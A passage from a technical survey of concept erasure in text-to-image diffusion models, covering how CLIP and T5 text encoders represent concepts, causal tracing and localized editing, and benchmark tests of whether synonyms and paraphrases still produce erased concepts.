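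Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) later qualified this result in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They tested whether the text embedding lacks information about which color belongs to which object, or whether the comparison with the image fails to use it. On pictures of simple colored shapes, CLIP chose the right caption over one with swapped colors only 56% of the time. They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the color of a given object from the text embedding alone. For "blue cylinder and red cube", the probe for cubes should output "red". The probes were 100% accurate on pairs of color and object that were absent from their training, compared with 12% for guessing.

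Probes can reach part of that score even if the encoder doesn't tie colors to objects. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to register colors without tying them to objects, probes on its text embeddings still reached 85%. The stronger evidence is the gap between 85% and the original score, along with the finding that applying one matrix to CLIP's text embeddings improved the matching of captions to pictures. A generator learns its own matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ from captioned pictures, so it could learn to use distinctions that CLIP's cosine similarity misses.

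### Phrases as sums of their parts

If word order counts for little, a phrase should lie near the average of its parts. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested this for phrases that combine two objects. They split the embedding $t$ of each phrase into two pieces:

$$t=\alpha\,t_A+\omega\,t_B+t_\perp$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the embeddings of the two objects on their own, and $t_\perp$ is the component orthogonal to both. The two weights were almost equal, with the first object's weight making up 51% to 53% of their sum. A picture's score for "A and B" correlated more strongly with the mean of its separate scores for A and B (0.82) than with the lower of the two (0.74), although a picture that lacks either object should score low. The component $t_\perp$, which carries the effect of words such as "and" and "or", had little influence. Swapping these two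 words changed the ranking of pictures about as much as a trivial rewording did.

This helps explain how a prompt can come close to a target without naming it. Suppose "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" each have a cosine of 0.5 with "horse" and have nothing else in common. If the prompt's vector is the sum of $n$ such word vectors, each with cosine $c$ to the target, its own cosine with the target is

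$$\frac{nc}{\sqrt{n^2c^2+n(1-c^2)}}$$

For three words this gives 0.71, and for six it gives 0.82. The parts that point toward "horse" add up, while the rest point in different directions and partly cancel. A prompt can thus lie closer to the target than any of its words. (The 0.5 is invented, and real context words share more than the horse, which reduces the gain.)

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) measured additivity in images by pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures, then comparing each picture's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. The mean cosine similarity was about 0.8 for CLIP and between 0.63 and 0.75 for image models trained on labeled pictures. They report the same pattern in the text encoders, which behave more like Word2Vec than like BERT. Word2Vec is an older method that gives each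 word one fixed vector, while BERT is a language model whose word vectors depend on context.

The raw cosine overstates additivity somewhat. An image encoder whose output did not depend on the background would still score 0.71 if the object and background vectors were at right angles, and 0.87 if their cosine were 0.5. CLIP's lead over other models is therefore more informative than the figure of 0.8.

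Additivity also suggests working backwards, from an embedding to the concepts in it. A method called SpLiCE does this with a fixed dictionary $D$ whose columns are the CLIP text embeddings of many words. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) presents it, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\lVert a-Dw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the embedding to explain. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the answer is a short list of words. Researchers built SpLiCE for images, but *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies it to text embeddings, with weights that can't be negative, to compare prompts before and after training.

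For erasure, such a list could reveal that a prompt refers to a horse without using the word. But the absence of "horse" from the list would prove little, because the penalty on the weights tends to select one of several nearly parallel columns and drop the others. The list for "steed" might contain "stallion" and give "horse" a weight of zero. The cosines around "dog" show how parallel CLIP's columns can be. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* also doesn't test whether changing a weight changes what a model does.

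Standard dictionary learning also produces a flat dictionary, with separate entries for corgis and greyhounds and no record that both are dogs. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds that hierarchy into the dictionary, though it studies dictionary learning in general, not CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP did represent a corgi as a shared "dog" part plus a part for the breed, removing the shared part would cover every breed, including those nobody had listed.

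CLIP's text encoder captures broad categories. In *CLIP also Understands Text* (2022), it sorted phrases into types with an average accuracy of 77% across three collections, compared with 65% for BERT, which has almost three times as many parameters. This ability is useful for pictures, where the broad type of a thing is often its most visible property. It may also explain why "cat" and "pig" lie close to "dog". Sorting by broad type is a much coarser task than telling a hound from a wolf.

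### Negation

A sum has no obvious way to express absence, and CLIP handles negation badly. Alshehri and colleagues ranked photographs by their similarity to "a" followed by an object's name, and then to "no" followed by the same name. The two rankings correlated at 0.94. For the prompts with "no", a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11% of the time. Five versions of CLIP with extra training on negation or word order scored between 9% and 19%, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

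The encoder nevertheless registers the negation. For *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on the vectors inside CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer, the classifier distinguished original from negated captions with at least 99% accuracy in all three CLIP models. When the researchers shifted the vectors in the direction the classifier had learned, the share of searches whose top result matched the request and left out the unwanted object rose from 45% to 54%. The classifier could have reached its accuracy by detecting "no" or "without", even if it did not link those words to the absent object, but the improvement in search shows that the direction carries at least some usable meaning.

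One proposed reason why captions teach negation poorly is that people rarely write what a picture doesn't show. Another is that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass".

Image generators inherit this weakness. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put an instruction to forget a concept before a request to draw it. For ten concepts, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP encoder to measure the cosine similarity between the whole prompt and a plain prompt for the concept. The instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average. A control prompt that repeated the concept lowered it by a similar amount, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of wording. Deleting the concept's tokens lowered it by 0.241. The instruction changed the finished pictures' similarity to the concept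 by less than 0.001.

These prompts contradict themselves because they forbid a concept and then ask for it. A fairer test only forbids the concept, and Zhang and colleagues tried a few such prompts on SDXL. When they asked for a picture that used nothing associated with Mickey Mouse, the model still drew him. They present these cases as examples and don't report a success rate.

Asking the generator to leave out a concept therefore can't replace editing the model to erase it. With guidance, the sampling program subtracts the concept arithmetically from the generator's predictions, but a prompt such as "a field without horses" relies on the encoder to represent the absence. The measurements suggest that this prompt's embedding is close to that of "a field with horses", so an unedited generator may draw horses, while a generator from which horses have been successfully erased should draw an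 empty field.

### Concepts that spread over several directions

So far the target has been a single point, such as the vector for "dog". A single point may not be enough for a broad concept. "Vehicle", for example, covers bicycles, ferries and tractors, whose pictures have little in common. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that earlier methods work well on narrow concepts, such as one cartoon character, but erase broad ones incompletely because they represent each concept with a single signal.

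If a concept has three modes whose directions are at right angles, their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt3=0.58$ with each of them. In UCE's formula with $\lambda=0.1$, an edit aimed at the average would move each mode by only 52% of the full correction, or 41% if there were five modes.

Cai and colleagues locate the modes by comparing pictures. They write up to 400 prompts that contain the concept, and a copy of each prompt that omits the concept but keeps the rest of the scene. The generator makes four pictures from every prompt, and CLIP's image encoder turns them into vectors. For each pair of prompts, they subtract each of the copy's four vectors from each of the original's four. The differences should reflect the concept and little of the scene. With 400 pairs, this yields 6,400 differences. A clustering algorithm groups them, and the center of each group is a prototype.

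A prototype in image space can't serve as a prompt, so a further step carries it over to text. Cai and colleagues start from a short sequence of random token vectors and adjust them until the frozen text encoder's output points as nearly as possible in the direction of the prototype:

$$\max_{p_T}\;\cos\!\big(p_I,\;\mathcal{E}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_I$ is the image prototype, $p_T$ is the sequence of token vectors, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the text encoder, whose output is taken at the end marker. The result works as a prompt for the generator, though it may not match any words a person could type.

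The prototypes are useful summaries, but they are weak evidence that a concept consists of separate modes. A clustering algorithm set to find a certain number of groups will return that number even if the data form a single uniform cloud. The prototypes also depend on the prompts, because the method has no pictures of ferries to compare if nobody writes a prompt about ferries.

### Nearest words in T5

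T5 was trained only on text, and distances between its vectors are even harder to interpret. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the T5 vector of an adjective meaning "unclothed" with the vectors of more than 30,000 words in T5's vocabulary. The three with the highest cosine similarity were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Three language models, when asked for the closest synonyms, all gave real ones.

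None of T5's three words is a synonym. "Girl" may be close because it often appears beside the adjective, and "lean" because it can fill the same place in a sentence. "Deer" has no obvious connection. Fan and colleagues attribute this to T5 working at the level of sentences and CLIP at the level of words, but that contrast is too simple because CLIP's training also compared whole captions. A likelier reason is that T5 learned to fill gaps from the surrounding text, and a word on its own has none. Its training also did not require synonyms to have a high cosine similarity.

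One word is a very small sample, and the result doesn't mean that T5 lacks information about synonyms. A generator trained with T5 learns its own mapping from the vectors to images, so it may draw the same animal for "horse" and "steed" even if their cosine similarity is low. Someone planning an erasure therefore can't rely on T5 distances to find the phrases that need attention. Fan and colleagues instead take synonyms from a language-processing toolkit and unrelated concepts from GPT-4o.

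In larger tests, too, wording can outweigh meaning. For *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) built 4,757 sets of three captions. Two have the same meaning in different words, such as "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The third copies the wording of the first but changes the meaning, here by putting the boats "far from the water". An encoder passes if it places each of the two equivalent captions closer to the other than to the third. CLIP-type text encoders often failed, and so did language models trained only on text, which tended to place captions closer together when they shared more words.

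The models did best when the altered caption named a different object, and worst when it only rearranged the words. Encoders should therefore distinguish "a horse by a fence" from "a donkey by a fence" more easily than they recognize a long paraphrase of either.

### Overlap in CLIP and in T5

Single words and pairs of captions leave out the variety of prompts in which a concept appears. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured overlap between whole groups of prompts. Their estimate for a target has two steps. They average the vectors of all prompts for each concept, and count another concept as a neighbor if its average is unusually close to the target's. The cutoff is the 25th percentile of all the distances between averages in the pool. Then they compute

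$$\hat\kappa=\text{share of target prompts within distance }\rho\text{ of some neighbor's prompt}$$

where $\rho$ is the median distance between the target's own prompts. A value of 1 means that every prompt for the target has a neighbor's prompt at least as close as a typical prompt for the target itself.

In SDXL's CLIP embeddings, nine of ten concepts (horse, pony, donkey, deer, dog, cat, bear, car and truck) had a value of 1, and castle had a value of 0. Wang and colleagues tested five concepts in FLUX.1's T5 encoder (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle), and all had a value of 0 at each of the four layers they examined.

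The CLIP and T5 numbers differ sharply but are not directly comparable. For CLIP, a concept's only possible neighbors were the other nine in the set. Castle was the only building among the ten, so its zero is unsurprising. For T5, each target had its own pool of plausible neighbors, such as "palace" for castle.

The zeros for T5 also arise early in the calculation. In the encoder's final output, related concepts were still nearest to each other, with "puppy" closest to "dog" and "pony" closest to "horse". But their distances were 1.6 to 3 times the cutoff, so none counted as neighbors and the share was zero.

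At the other extreme, a value of 1 in CLIP may partly reflect scenery that the prompts share. If "a horse in a field" is closer to "a donkey in a field" than to "a horse on a beach", the estimate will be high even though the encoder distinguishes the two animals. Wang and colleagues don't take the comparison as proof that T5 is less entangled in general, but it fits the expectation that a text encoder trained on language separates concepts more finely. Finer separation would make it easier for an edit to treat "horse" and "donkey" differently. The comparison doesn't measure whether an edit would miss synonyms.

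### From cosine similarity to a picture

Cosine similarity sets the size of UCE's shifts and also determines the outcome in any method that selects phrases by distance. Cai and colleagues, for instance, apply a prototype only if its cosine similarity with the user's prompt passes a threshold, so a prompt below the threshold gets no protection.

Cosine similarity is much less closely related to the generated picture, because it gives every direction equal weight and a generator does not. For example, the vectors $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.99,\,0.141)$ have a cosine of 0.99. A matrix that multiplies the second entry by ten turns them into $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.99,\,1.41)$, which have a cosine of 0.57. A generator can enlarge a small difference between embeddings in the same way, which may be how an unedited model draws clearly different animals for "dog" and "cat" although their cosine is 0.91.

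For the same reason, a low similarity doesn't prove that a phrase is safe to ignore. Most of the CLIP measurements above also use one summary vector per phrase, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 77 vectors per prompt as input. In SDXL, Wang and colleagues found that six of the nine concepts with complete overlap in CLIP's embeddings had no overlap inside the generator by the same estimate.

Distances are still useful for choosing what to test. A researcher can use a list like the one in *CRCE* to predict that an edit erasing "dog" will probably also damage "cat" and "pig", and that prompts for "hound" and "guide dog" will probably still produce dogs. But the researcher has to change an embedding and look at the resulting picture to find out which differences between embeddings matter to a generator.

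## Interventions that locate a concept in the encoder or the generator

To find which part of a prompt's signal makes a horse appear, researchers change one internal vector while the model runs and compare the resulting pictures.

### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing began in research on language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "A photo of a dog in a forest", the method compares three runs:

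1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers store the output of its layers.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vector of "dog", before the text encoder's first layer. The picture then no longer matches the prompt.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the output of one layer with the stored clean version. If that layer is in the generator, they do this at every denoising step.

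If the dog comes back, the restored output carried enough information to produce it. Basu and colleagues measured this with the CLIP score between the picture and its caption $c$:

$$\text{effect of a layer}=\big|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}},c)-\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}},c)\,\big|$$

People judged restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute, and their judgments were used to decide how high a score counts as a recovery. The tracing then covered objects, styles, colors and actions. The object captions combined 24 everyday things with 7 locations to make 168 prompts.

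### One site in CLIP, many in the generator

Basu and colleagues found that restoring a single site in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the first self-attention layer (where tokens exchange information) at the last token of the subject, brought the attribute back. That token is "dog" in "a dog in a forest", and for a painter's style it is the last token of the painter's name. The site was the same for all four attributes, and restoring any other layer of the encoder had little effect.

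One possible reason is that all later layers build on the first one, while a repair to a later layer comes after the noise has spread. This can't be the whole explanation, because tracing in language models usually points to middle layers. *TIE* (2026) provides some independent evidence that CLIP's first layer has a special role, since it uses attention in that layer as a signal of how strongly the encoder ties an attribute to its object.

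In the generator, by contrast, many of the 70 layers could restore an attribute, and which ones did so varied by attribute. The first self-attention layer, for example, restored style but not objects. Even when Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole embedding, some single layers brought back nearly the original picture. The stored output of such a layer probably already contains a half-formed dog, so the layer may pass the dog along without holding the model's knowledge of dogs.

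Basu and colleagues' erasure method, Diff-QuickFix, edits the layer that tracing identified in CLIP's text encoder, the first self-attention layer. It applies a formula like UCE's to one matrix in that layer and takes less than a second. The edit worked there, but the same edit in any of the other eleven self-attention layers barely changed the pictures.

### SDXL, DeepFloyd and a different test

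Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the single site again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which has two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that the site arises only in models whose sole text encoder is CLIP. In SDXL, restoring a layer in one encoder may not help much if the other encoder still passes on noise. When they traced the generators, they found that about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore an attribute, while DeepFloyd had no strong site.

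Their replacement, LocoGen, starts from an intact prompt. To find the layers that control Snoopy, they give most of the generator's cross-attention layers the embedding of "Snoopy" and a few adjacent layers the embedding of "a dog". If the picture then shows an ordinary dog, those few layers control Snoopy. They move this window of $m$ adjacent layers through the generator's $M$ cross-attention layers, which gives $M-m+1$ positions to try, and look for the smallest $m$ that works.

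The table gives the layer where the controlling window starts. "Facts" are prompts such as "the British Monarch", where the aim was to update the person shown.

| Model | Objects | Styles | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies by prompt | varies by prompt | varies by prompt |

The windows were small, and in SDXL five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control objects. Five people compared pictures made with and without the swap and judged that the attribute had changed in 93% of comparisons.

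This seems to contradict the 2023 study, in which cross-attention layers hardly mattered. But the two experiments test different things.

### Restoring a signal and removing it

Suppose the signal for a horse can reach the picture by two routes, A and B. They could be two layers or two tokens. What an experiment finds at A depends on how the routes combine:

| Intervention | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed |
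|---|---|---|
| Corrupt both, then restore A | The horse returns | No horse |
| Keep B, remove A | The horse remains | The horse disappears |

Causal tracing and LocoGen test the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in different ways. In causal tracing, restoring one layer while the others receive noise doesn't bring an object back into the image. LocoGen replaces the prompt in selected layers, and changing it in two of them is enough to remove the object.

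The left-hand column is the dangerous case for erasure. Tracing would correctly show that route A can produce a horse, but an edit that closed A would not remove the horse, because route B would still work. So even if restoring a signal at one site brings back a concept, the model may also be able to reach that concept from elsewhere.

### The markers after the last word

CLIP's end markers are a clear example of routes that work separately. "A horse in a field" fills six of the 77 positions, counting the start marker. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the other 71 with end markers, each of which can draw on the whole prompt.

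Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, tested the end markers with a prompt that described an unsafe concept without naming it. They set the markers' cross-attention weights to zero, a few at a time. With all of them at zero, the model still drew the person in the prompt but not the implied concept, which came back when only one or two markers were left active. They also found that the end markers within a prompt have very similar vectors, which would explain why so few are enough to produce the concept.

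That demonstration used a simple example, but Chen and colleagues also compared edits that target different positions. They used 931 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe requests, many of which don't state the concept outright. A detector flagged 34.7% of the unedited model's pictures. Editing the cross-attention matrices with the vector at the keyword lowered this to 22.8%, and editing them with the vector at the first end marker lowered it to 5.1%.

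The choice of position explains only part of that improvement, because the edit also needed examples of many wordings. The edit at the end marker used 20 synonyms for the concept, each placed in 15 sentence templates. With a single synonym, the detector still flagged 19.9% of pictures, and with a single template it flagged 25.0%.

*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the positions by setting the cross-attention values of only some tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the content words removed Snoopy when the prompt named him. When the prompt only implied a concept, zeroing the end markers after the last word worked better. If the same holds for horses, the horse in "a horse in a field" depends mostly on the position of the word "horse", while the horse in "a jockey at a racetrack" depends more on the end markers.

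### Dispersal in T5

The same experiment showed no such division in FLUX, whose main encoder is T5. Neither silencing the content words nor silencing the end markers reliably removed the target, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to T5's two-way attention. For T5 models, their erasure method therefore averages the vectors of all the real tokens in the target's name or description instead of using a single position.

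FLUX also receives a summary vector from CLIP, so part of the concept could bypass T5. Another experiment suggests that the CLIP path is weak for simple objects. Exchanging the value vectors of a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt inside FLUX's attention layers changed the animal, while exchanging the keys had little effect. Intervening on all the values can therefore change the concept even when intervening on selected tokens is unreliable.

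In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about T5, that meaning is usually concentrated in one or two tokens. They encoded a full prompt, kept the vector of a single token, replaced all the others with padding vectors, and generated an image from the result with FLUX. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and the vector at "lic" alone was enough to produce a pelican. In 89% of cases, at least one token of a word or expression was enough to produce what the whole word or expression describes.

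These results are compatible because Kaplan and colleagues tested which token is enough to produce a concept, while Zhou and colleagues tested whether the concept remains when some tokens are removed. The token "lic" can be enough to produce a pelican even if other positions also carry enough information to produce one.

Kaplan and colleagues also found some of this overlap between words. They checked 15,950 pairs of items from the same prompts, and in 11% of the pairs the vectors of one item also made the model draw the other. In "tree reflection in the lake", for instance, the vector at "reflection" contained information from "lake". An edit to the vector of "horse" might therefore miss information about the horse in a neighboring word's vector.

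Basu and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2024 study when they used LocoGen's findings to make edits. They changed the key and value matrices of the controlling layers so that the last token of the target's name mapped to a replacement. This worked in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL but not in DeepFloyd. They attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, where tokens after the name also hold information about the target.

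Language-model encoders may hold a forbidden concept in additional places. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study mainly of Qwen-Image, attributes a semantic role even to the template tokens around the user's prompt.

### The path of the name

The object captions in the 2023 study all name the object. The method also requires the caption to contain a name or identifiable phrase for the object, because the researchers have to know which tokens to corrupt. "The last subject token" has no clear meaning in "a jockey at a racetrack" if the subject of interest is the horse. Causal tracing in CLIP therefore found only the path that a concept takes when the prompt names it.

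The "facts" in the LocoGen study come closest to an exception. One of them, "The British Monarch", identifies a person by description. In SDXL, the layers that controlled such prompts began at 45, while those for objects began at 15. In DeepFloyd, the starting layer differed even between two descriptions of the same type. It was layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and layer 12 for "The President of the United States".

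This is weak evidence that descriptions and names depend on different layers, because the facts concerned people and the objects included cartoon characters. A better test would keep the target fixed and change only the wording, for example by running LocoGen on "Snoopy" and on "Charlie Brown's beagle" and comparing the layers it identifies. If the layers differed, the description would probably still produce Snoopy after an edit confined to the layers for the name.

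### Localization compared with editing

Even for a single wording, knowing where a signal passes may not show where to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They used 652 facts that the model knew, such as the location of a landmark. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the layer:

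$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a layer raised the probability in the corrupted run to 0.6 (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.65.

Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to write a false fact into one layer at a time, and found that layers with a high tracing effect were not better places to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative. They also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them. Across all their variants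 and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

To explain this, they propose that a language model builds up a fact over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

In image generators too, an edit can succeed in layers that seem unimportant in tracing. The 2023 tracing study found that cross-attention layers mattered little, yet UCE erases most named objects by editing only those layers.

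Tracing and editing agree on CLIP's first layer, which is evidence that tracing can show where to edit a concept, but the evidence is limited. Basu and colleagues compared layers by averaging over objects, styles and facts. Because tracing pointed to the same layer for every concept, they couldn't test whether differences in tracing results between concepts predict where each one is best edited. Predictions of this kind failed in GPT-J.

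Localization is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes it as a standard first step for many interventions, but notes that transformers can hold the same information in many components.

### What localized edits gain

The clearest benefit so far is less damage to other concepts. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended localization to newer generators, including FLUX and PixArt-α, an image model that uses T5. They measured how much a token $j$ of the target's name adds to each image location $i$ in a given block of the network:

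$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert \sum_{h}\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\rVert$$

Here $h$ runs over the parallel parts of the attention layer, $\text{attn}$ is the attention weight, $v$ the value vector and $W_o$ the output matrix. They averaged this quantity over the picture and selected the blocks with the highest values. To check the selection, they gave only those blocks a neutral prompt, such as one with "a character" in place of "the Batman".

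Some concepts were much easier to localize than others. In PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough to remove the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, the swap removed characters, places and celebrities far more effectively than animals. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely, which would make a horse a poor candidate for a localized edit in that model.

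They also erased 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α, one at a time, by training only five blocks. This removed the styles about as well as training the whole generator and did less damage to related styles. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, applied a similar measure to generators that build a picture from coarse grids to fine ones. They found that a concept doesn't sit in one layer but appears at certain coarse scales and in a small share of positions. They then tried two ways of erasing violent content from a model called Infinity-8B, both limited to the top 5% of locations:

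| Version | Pictures flagged as violent | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,282 | 29.3 |
| Neutral prompt at the selected locations | 251 | 46.2 |
| Training at the selected locations | 306 | 30.1 |

FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a reference set, so lower is better. Swapping the prompt removed slightly more of the violent pictures but made ordinary pictures much worse, so finding the right 5% didn't by itself make the intervention harmless.

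*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduces HiRM, a method that builds on the site in CLIP. Lee and colleagues initially pushed the first block's output for the target concept in random directions. This erased the target but badly degraded unrelated pictures, whose CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187. They suspect that early layers hold basic features that many concepts share.

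HiRM therefore changes the weights in one place and measures success in another. It trains only the first of CLIP's twelve blocks, but sets the goal at the output of the last one:

$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(12)}-k\,s_t\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t^{(12)}$ is the last block's vector at token $t$ of a prompt with the target, $s_t$ is the corresponding vector for a more general term, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh", and $k$ sets the strength. (Another version uses random vectors for $s_t$.)

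Lee and colleagues compared the methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 kinds of object with 60 styles:

| Method | Part edited | Erased object absent | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM | First block of CLIP | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| Diff-QuickFix | First self-attention layer of CLIP | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| ESD | Generator | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| UCE | Cross-attention in the generator | 94.3% | 39.4% |

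HiRM and Diff-QuickFix, which both edit CLIP's first block, spared other objects far better than ESD and UCE did. Their scores on objects differ only slightly, so HiRM's last-block goal adds little there. The four methods differ in more than where they edit, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from editing the first block. The scores also don't show whether a model with "horse" erased would still draw one when asked for a "steed".

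Replacing FLUX's CLIP encoder with one edited by HiRM modestly reduced the share of explicit images on a benchmark of unsafe prompts, from 4.5% to 3.2%. ESD and Concept Ablation, which both train the generator, reduced it to 2.9% and 1.8%. HiRM leaves T5, FLUX's other text encoder, unedited, so the generator still receives T5's full encoding of the target concept.

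## Tests with synonyms, descriptions and paraphrases

Researchers measure leakage directly by erasing a concept, prompting for it in other words, and counting the images in which it still appears. The results vary widely, even for the same edit. Most edits that block the concept's name leave some of its synonyms working, and edits that also block the synonyms often damage neighboring concepts.

### Twenty objects and their other names

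The phrases around "dog" in *CRCE* are part of a larger erasure test covering 20 objects, each with 15 coreferent phrases and 15 neighbor concepts written by ChatGPT-o1. The researchers used ten of each for training and five for testing. For "horse", the training phrases include "mare" and "steed", and the test phrases include "thoroughbred" and "wild horse". The test neighbors include donkeys, llamas and giraffes. The researchers erased each object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, a yes-or-no question about whether each picture generated afterward showed the concept.

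Their own method, also called CRCE, adds two terms to ESD's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}}+\frac1M\sum_{s} w_s\lVert\epsilon_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2+\frac1N\sum_{n} w_n\lVert\epsilon_\theta(n)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(n)\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is ESD's target prediction for "horse". The first sum trains the generator to make the same prediction for coreferent phrases $s$, and the second trains it to preserve its predictions for neighbor concepts $n$. Each training step draws $M=5$ phrases and $N=3$ neighbors at random from the training lists. The weights range from 0.2 to 1 and reflect ChatGPT's confidence in each entry; for example, "mare" has a weight of 1 and "steed" has a weight of 0.4.

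Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a rival method, *MACE*, that needs no synonyms. Other tokens in a prompt also carry the target. When they replaced the vector at "puppy" with the vector at the last end marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore applies a formula like UCE's to the tokens around the name. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, these tokens get the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had mentioned the sky instead. A short training stage then lowers the attention weights of the name itself in the parts of the picture where the target appears.

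The table shows how often Qwen2-VL recognized the concept in the pictures. An ideal edit would score zero in the first two columns and match the unedited model in the last.

| Edit | Target, by name | Target, by unlisted coreferent phrases | Unlisted neighbor concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33% | 91.60% | 80.63% |
| ESD | 3.33% | 39.92% | 69.89% |
| UCE | 1.27% | 8.40% | 14.58% |
| MACE | 2.10% | 9.05% | 68.84% |
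| RealEra | 48.88% | 72.60% | 77.15% |
| CRCE | 1.25% | 26.31% | 79.56% |

When the prompt names the target, ESD, UCE, MACE and CRCE erase it about equally well. When the prompt uses other phrases for the target, ESD still draws it about 40% of the time. UCE draws it only 8.40% of the time, but it also fails to draw most neighbor concepts. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that UCE recognizes synonyms, since a model that can no longer draw donkeys and giraffes will probably fail on "thoroughbred" too. RealEra, which erases random vectors near the target, preserves neighbors well but removes little. The researchers had to rebuild it from its description, so the original might do better.

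CRCE keeps neighbors almost as well as the unedited model does, but it fails to remove the target about three times as often as MACE. MACE loses 12 percentage points on neighbors. If both failures count equally, MACE, which uses no list, does slightly better on phrases outside CRCE's list: its average of "target removed" and "neighbor kept" is 79.9%, compared with 76.6% for CRCE.

CRCE's 26.31% is probably also too low. *CRCE* tried sixteen combinations of $M$ and $N$ and reported the one that did best on these same test phrases. The other fifteen leaked between 31% and 56%. All four combinations with $M=N$ leaked more than plain ESD, and nobody has explained why. *CRCE* attributes this to interference between long lists, but the worst result came from using one phrase of each kind. The test is also easier than it sounds, because four of the five test phrases for "horse" contain the word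 "horse" (the exception is "thoroughbred").

### What an unedited model draws from a synonym

A synonym can leak an erased concept only if it produced that concept before the erasure. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore tested their synonyms on the unedited model first. They collected synonyms for ten kinds of object from ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image searches, generated pictures from them with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and labeled the pictures with ResNet-50, an image classifier. They kept a synonym only if the correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions for more than half of its pictures.

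Even for the synonyms that passed, the classifier's first guess was right only 58.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the original names. Judged by first guesses alone, an unedited model would appear to have erased the concept from 41.5% of these pictures. In the extreme case of "cassette deck", the classifier never ranked "cassette player" first, but ranked it in the top five for 95% of the pictures. Counting all five guesses raises the baseline for synonyms to 92.5%, which leaves much more room to measure a drop after editing.

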